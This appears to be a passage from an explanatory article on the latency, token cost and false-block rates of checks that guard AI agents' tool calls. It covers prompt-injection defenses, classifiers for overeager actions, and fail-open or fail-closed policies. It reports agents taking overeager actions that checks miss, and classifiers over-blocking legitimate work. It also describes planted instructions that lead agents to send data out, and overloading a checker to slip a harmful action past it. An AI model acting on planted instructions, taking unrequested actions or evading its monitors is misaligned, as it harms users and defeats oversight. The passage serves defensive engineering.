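Either of the model's jobs takes about 630,000 times as long as a coded check. The agent's own model also takes seconds to choose each call, so the delay from coded checks would not be noticeable. Setup can be quick too. Argus, which checks an agent's requests to the operating system, took 21 milliseconds on average to attach to an agent, according to Kashyap and colleagues. That figure excludes the time a process waits when Argus holds a request for a model to judge.

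He and colleagues timed complete AgentDojo tasks, including any extra model calls that a defense makes:

| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Compared with no defense | Llama 3.3 70B | Compared with no defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5 s | – | 14.2 s | – |
| Six detectors | 6.7–25.8 s | 0.6–2.2 times | 11.8–29.5 s | 0.8–2.1 times |
| AttriGuard | 32.4 s | 2.8 times | 41.2 s | 2.9 times |
| IPIGuard | 102.9 s | 9.0 times | 51.5 s | 3.6 times |
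| CaMeL | 165.5 s | 14.4 times | 105.4 s | 7.4 times |

They describe IPIGuard and CaMeL as one to two orders of magnitude (10 to 100 times) slower than the undefended agent. Their own measurements show 3.6 to 14.4 times, and only CaMeL on Gemini exceeds ten. That is still a big difference for users, who at 14.4 times wait almost three minutes for an answer instead of 11 seconds.

Much of the extra time is probably spent generating output, since a model produces it one token at a time. Gemini produced 28 times as many output tokens with CaMeL as with no defense, and 15 times as many with IPIGuard.

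All of these tasks contained a planted instruction, which distorts the comparison. The undefended Gemini agent spent part of its 11 seconds carrying out the attacker's instruction. Some detectors look fast because they shortened what the agent had to read, which sometimes kept it from completing the task. With PIGuard, tasks took 6.7 seconds on average, but the agent completed only 11% of them.

Dividing the average time by the share of tasks completed gives a fairer comparison. On Gemini, this comes to 35 seconds of running time per completed task without a defense, about 61 with either PIGuard or AttriGuard, 173 with IPIGuard and 392 with CaMeL.

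### A session of 100 calls

Suppose the office assistant makes 100 tool calls in a session, and Shavit's times apply. In the full version of the audit, the code flagged 26.5% of legitimate calls. Each review took an average of 2.3 requests to the model, because the reviewer could run small tests, such as checking whether a recipient appears in the user's request.

| Design | Model requests for checking | Added delay |
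|---|---|---|
| One plan, then coded rules | 1 | 3.6 s |
| The same, with a model reviewing flagged calls | About 62 | 99 s |
| A model reviews every call | About 230 | 360 s |

The 100 coded checks in the first design take about half a millisecond in total. Better rules would make the second design faster. Without the ordering rules, and with local reads exempt, the code flagged 10.2% of legitimate calls. At that rate, the delay would fall to about 40 seconds.

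In all three designs, the default for calls that get no verdict doesn't change the delay as long as the checker answers. A default-allow filter saves time only if the harness runs the call without waiting, and then the filter can't stop it. The developer could also set a time limit, say two seconds, and let the call through when it expires. But with a reviewer that typically needs 3.6 seconds, most calls would run unchecked.

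Token use follows the same pattern. A review took about 2,100 input tokens and 90 output tokens, so reviewing all 100 calls would take about 210,000 input and 9,000 output tokens. Reviewing only the 26.5% that the code flagged would take about 56,000 input and 2,400 output tokens.

Sending fewer calls to a model is therefore the obvious way to save time. In Claude Code, most file reads and project edits skip the classifier, so the remaining overhead comes mainly from shell commands and network operations, according to Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation. Anthropic explains that the classifier's slower second stage reads almost the same text as the first, so it can reuse nearly all of the first stage's cached input. In newer versions, Anthropic's servers can review actions as part of the requests the agent already makes to its model, which removes the separate classifier requests.

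Checks on short texts can add very few tokens. In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) measured four defenses against poisoned memories, which are planted texts that an agent stores and later retrieves as facts. Searching for suspicious phrases and checking where a text came from used no extra tokens. Having a model judge each new conversation turn added 1.5% to token use, having it judge each retrieved memory added 3.0%, and all four defenses together added 4.5%. The model judged each turn or memory separately, without rereading the whole conversation.

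Scanning tool results for planted instructions also takes time, but Anthropic recommends doing it live. Once a poisoned result has led the agent to send data out, the log shows only a successful, authorized call, so a reviewer would later find little evidence of the attack. A small, fast model can do the scanning.

People are usually the slowest checkers, because the agent has to wait until somebody looks at the screen. Vorwerck reports that work across several code repositories at Gusto used to stall on requests for folder access and now runs without interruption in auto mode. Anthropic says that, among its business customers, developers who use auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). Those developers chose the mode themselves, though, so they may already have been more productive.

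### How small false-block rates add up

If a checker wrongly blocks a share b of legitimate calls, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false block in n checked calls is

1 − (1 − b)ⁿ.

Auto mode's classifier had a false-block rate of 0.4% on Anthropic's own traffic. For 200 checked calls, this gives

1 − 0.996²⁰⁰ ≈ 55%.

The chance of at least one false block is 18% over 50 calls and 98% over 1,000. Even a rate that looks negligible for a single call makes one likely in a long session.

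Real errors aren't independent, so the formula tends to overstate how many sessions a checker disturbs. In Bhowmik's measurements, the model that judged retrieved memories dropped 2.2% of them, and each question retrieved ten. If the errors had been independent, about 20% of the questions would have lost at least one memory, but only 14.9% did. The model that judged conversation turns blocked the same three of 750 turns in each of three runs. A checker that blocks a particular text or command tends to block it every time, which leaves other sessions undisturbed but makes the problem more persistent for the affected user.

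About 10% of Gusto's sessions since mid-May 2026 have included a denial, correct or not. With a false-block rate of 0.4% and independent errors, false blocks alone would produce that share in sessions of about 26 checked calls. Gusto's sessions may be short, or its blocks may cluster in a few of them.

The false-block rate also depends heavily on the work. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test of auto mode, used 128 requests that left the task's scope or risk unclear. The classifier wrongly blocked 31.9% of the acceptable actions it reviewed, according to besthub.dev's summary of the results, *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* At that rate, ten checked calls would almost certainly include a false block. The 0.4% comes from ordinary work, where few actions are this ambiguous, so a developer whose users often write vague requests will probably see a rate in between.

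### Recovering from a block

The harm from a false block depends on whether the agent can continue. At a false-block rate of 0.4%, the classifier makes an average of 0.8 false blocks in a session with 200 checked calls. If every block ended the session, more than half of such sessions would fail. In Claude Code, the agent instead receives the refusal and tries something else, so Anthropic says a false block usually leads to a single retry.

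Argus provides the best evidence that stopping only the offending process works. With the model GLM-5.2, Argus raised a false alarm in 27.9% of harmless runs, but the share of tasks completed fell only from 98.4% to 97.6%. CaMeL raised false alarms in 4.7% of runs with GPT-5.1, yet completion fell from 98.4% to 77.0%. The two tests used different models, and much of CaMeL's drop probably comes from planning without seeing the data, not from blocks. Even so, someone comparing only the false-alarm rates would choose CaMeL, although agents completed more tasks with Argus.

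Letting the agent continue also gives it more chances to do harm, so Kashyap and colleagues end the session after ten interventions. They chose ten because it was the smallest limit that no harmless session came near in their pilot tests. Ending the session at the first violation would let an attacker stop the user's work at any time with one planted instruction.

An agent can recover from a wrong block only if it has another acceptable way to do the task. When a checker blocks a coding agent's command, the agent can often use a different one. But if a checker wrongly blocks the office assistant's email to Dana, there may be no other way to get the summary to her. In the live tests of AttriGuard by Ahad and colleagues, the agent recovered from none of the nine wrong blocks. When an action has no alternative, the user needs a way to release the blocked call.

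Measuring only task completion can miss wrong blocks. In Bhowmik's study, dropping memories had no detectable effect on the accuracy of the agent's answers, but a blind review found a good reason for only two of 50 sampled drops. The questions apparently didn't depend on most of the dropped memories, though a later question might.

Small differences in accuracy are also easy to misread. A defense that never blocked anything appeared to change accuracy in one conversation by nine points because the runs varied. An earlier version of the study attributed a loss of 4.4 points to the memory filter, but 2.9 of them came from comparing two different models. The remaining 1.5 could have been due to chance.

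### When the checker doesn't answer

A checker can crash, time out or return something the harness can't read. Suppose that happens for 1 call in 1,000. If the check fails closed, it blocks another 0.1% of legitimate calls, and a session with 200 checked calls has an 18% chance of at least one such block. Retrying turns many short outages into delays, but it can't help if the service stays down. According to Anthropic, Claude Code retries up to ten times after a temporary error from its model service, with increasing pauses between attempts.

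If the check fails open, 0.1% of harmful calls run unchecked. This raises the share of harmful calls missed from 17% to about 17.1% for a filter that already misses 17%, but doubles it to about 0.2% for a gate that misses 0.1%. By this arithmetic, failing open adds few missed calls when the checker is mediocre and outages are rare, so it can seem sensible for a filter aimed at honest mistakes.

But the arithmetic assumes that failures happen at random, and an attacker may be able to cause them. For example, an attacker could overload the checker with events, then perform the harmful action. Argus guards against this by denying any restricted operation that it can't record. Failures can also last much longer than expected if nothing else stops working, as with the bioweapon filters that Anthropic left off for 11 months.

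Failing closed, by contrast, causes problems that everyone notices, which is why Anthropic moved Claude Cowork's agent loop out of the virtual machine. If the virtual machine fails to start, the agent still can't run code, but it can now respond to the user and help find the fault. Blocking only the dangerous action when something fails seems the right aim for most products.

Claude Code likewise denies only the action that got no verdict, though it can end the agent's turn after ten responses in a row without one. Argus is harsher and kills a process if the verdict arrives too late. If Argus itself stops, any process it was holding stays frozen, so an unattended job could remain stuck until an administrator notices.

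One product can fail in different ways at different points. In Claude Code, an agent can hand part of its work to a subagent, and the classifier reviews that work before the main agent reads the subagent's report. Anthropic says that if the classifier is unavailable, the main agent still gets the report, with a note to verify the work before acting on it, so this check fails open. The risk is limited because the subagent's actions went through the normal checks, but a misleading report could still influence what the main agent does next.

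### The expected cost of a check

A developer can combine these costs in one formula:

expected cost per task = t·v + b·B + a·s·H

- t is the added delay, and v is the cost of waiting for one unit of time.
- b is the share of legitimate tasks that the check stops, and B is the cost of stopping one.
- a is the number of attacks per task, s is the share of them that succeed, and H is the cost of a success.

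For overeager actions, a is the number the agent attempts per task, and s is the share the check misses. If a check adds noticeable token costs, they belong in the formula too.

Now compare a strict policy with a lenient one that takes the same time. The strict policy is cheaper if the harm it prevents costs more than the extra work it blocks:

a × (s_lenient − s_strict) × H > (b_strict − b_lenient) × B

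Shavit's results provide the rates. The strict policy, the full audit, blocks 31.1% of benign tasks and lets 2.0% of attacks succeed. The lenient policy, without ordering rules and with local reads exempt, blocks 8.8% and lets 4.3% succeed. If there is one attack per 1,000 tasks, the strict policy pays only if

H / B > 0.223 / (0.001 × 0.023) ≈ 9,700.

A successful attack would have to do about 9,700 times as much harm as a blocked task. If a blocked task takes five minutes of the user's time, the attack would have to do harm equal to about 800 hours of work. Emptying a company's bank account could easily do that much harm, but leaking one message from the bank probably wouldn't.

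The threshold is lower for adding the lenient policy to a system that has no audit. Without any audit, 45.7% of the attacks succeeded, so adding the lenient policy prevents far more of them than switching from lenient to strict does. Adding it is worthwhile if a successful attack does about 210 times as much harm as a blocked task, or about 18 hours' worth in the same example. The threshold rises to about 610 times if every flagged call counts as a block.

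The threshold of 9,700 is imprecise. The measured difference in attack success has a 95% interval of 0.7 to 4.2 percentage points, which alone puts the threshold anywhere from about 5,300 to 32,000. The strict policy also blocks more than it needs to. If it too exempts local reads, it blocks 23.2% of tasks with the same attack success, and the threshold drops to about 6,300.

How often the model follows attacks matters much more. Shavit's rates come from an old version of GPT-4o that followed nearly half of the attacks. Suppose a newer model follows 0.1%, and each policy stops the same proportion of those attacks as before. The threshold then rises from 9,700 to about 4.4 million, and hardly any office task would justify the strict policy. But if persistent attackers attack every task instead of one in 1,000, the threshold falls by a factor of 1,000, to about 4,400.

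The formula also shows why recovery is worth so much. With only the first stage of auto mode's classifier, Anthropic measured 8.5% false blocks and 6.6% missed overeager actions. With both stages, the figures were 0.4% and 17%. If 1 in 10,000 calls is overeager, using the first stage alone pays only if

H / B > 0.081 / (0.0001 × 0.104) ≈ 7,800.

If a false block leads to a ten-second retry, using the first stage alone is worthwhile when a missed action would waste more than about 22 hours of work. That threshold rises to 7,800 hours if a false block ends the session and wastes an hour. In practice, though, the first stage alone would make about 17 false blocks in 200 checked calls, close to the 20 at which Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

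Averages are a poor guide when a single loss could be too large to absorb. If one fraudulent transfer could bankrupt a company, the company has good reason to pay more for protection than the formula justifies, just as people buy insurance that costs more than their expected loss.

### Choosing a check for each tool

The same reasoning works for single calls. If a check costs k per call in delay and wrong blocks, and stops a share r of harmful calls that would each cost H, it pays when the share of calls that are harmful exceeds

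k / (r × H).

The next table applies this to the office assistant, with all losses in minutes of the user's time. Answering a prompt takes half a minute, and users reject 60% of harmful requests, about the same share as participants in Yan's experiment did when they judged every action. The other figures are invented but plausible.

| Call | Check | Cost per call | Harmful calls stopped | Cost of a harmful call | Pays if more than this share is harmful |
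|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New calendar entry | Ask the user | 0.5 | 60% | 5 | 1 in 6 |
| Web page | Model review | 0.08 | 90% | 600 | 1 in 6,750 |
| Email | Ask the user every time | 0.5 | 60% | 600 | 1 in 720 |
| Email | Coded recipient rule, then ask about exceptions | 0.025 | 54% | 600 | 1 in 13,000 |
| Payment | Ask the user | 0.5 | 60% | 2,400 | 1 in 2,880 |

The web page is delayed by a 3.6-second review and has a 1% chance of being wrongly blocked, which takes two minutes to sort out. The recipient rule interrupts the user for 5% of legitimate emails. It flags 90% of harmful ones, and the user then rejects 60% of those.

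On these figures, asking about every new calendar entry isn't worthwhile, because a wrong entry takes only five minutes to fix. For email, the recipient rule provides most of the protection with a twentieth of the burden on the user. Asking about all the other emails would stop another 6% of harmful ones, which is worthwhile only if more than about 1 in 76 emails is harmful. A user who sends a few emails a day might still prefer to read each one first. But people become less attentive as prompts accumulate, so they may well answer a rare prompt about an unfamiliar recipient more carefully.

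If only 1 in 10,000 calls is harmful, the web review and the payment prompt are not worthwhile in every case, but both are if limited to risky calls. For web requests, those are the calls made after the assistant has read private data. At that rate, a payment prompt is worthwhile when a wrong payment would do harm equal to more than about 140 hours of work, so the user could set an amount above which the assistant has to ask. Coded limits on the payee and the number of payments add almost no burden and can apply to every payment.

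This leads to the following choices:

| Call | Check | If the checker doesn't answer |
|---|---|---|
| Read the calendar or search mail | None, but the harness records that the assistant has read private data | Run the call and assume that the data was private |
| Fetch a web page after reading private data | List of approved sites, with a model reviewing other addresses | Don't fetch it |
| Add a calendar entry without outside guests | None, but the user can undo it | Run the call |
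| Send an email or invite an outside guest | Coded recipient rule, then ask about exceptions | Hold the message |
| Make a payment | Coded rules for payee, amount and number of payments, then ask above a set amount | Don't pay |
| Show the final summary | Filter for suspicious links | Show the text with its links disabled |

Leaving reads unchecked is safe only while the later rows cover every way of sending data out, including any tool the developer adds in future.

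Claude Code's defaults are similar. Its classifier also blocks messages that contain sensitive details unless the user has authorized sending those details to that recipient. A tool's developer can mark the tool as requiring an answer from the user. In auto mode, Claude Code then prompts the user even if a rule would allow the call, which would suit a payment tool.

Claude Code's exemption for edits in the project folder is riskier than it looks. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, auto mode let 115 harmful actions through, and the published rates imply that 51 of them never reached the classifier. The paper attributes the misses particularly to unmonitored file edits. An edit is easy to undo only until something acts on it. If a payment program reads its list of payees from a spreadsheet, a change to that spreadsheet should get the same check as a payment.

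According to He and colleagues, OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, has ranked prompt injection as the top risk for applications built on language models for three years. The choices above fit that ranking, since the strictest checks are on the calls an outside attacker would most want to control. But developers still need their own estimates of a and H. For example, an assistant that reads only its company's internal calendar faces few injection attempts, so its developer might do better to focus on catching payments that nobody asked for.
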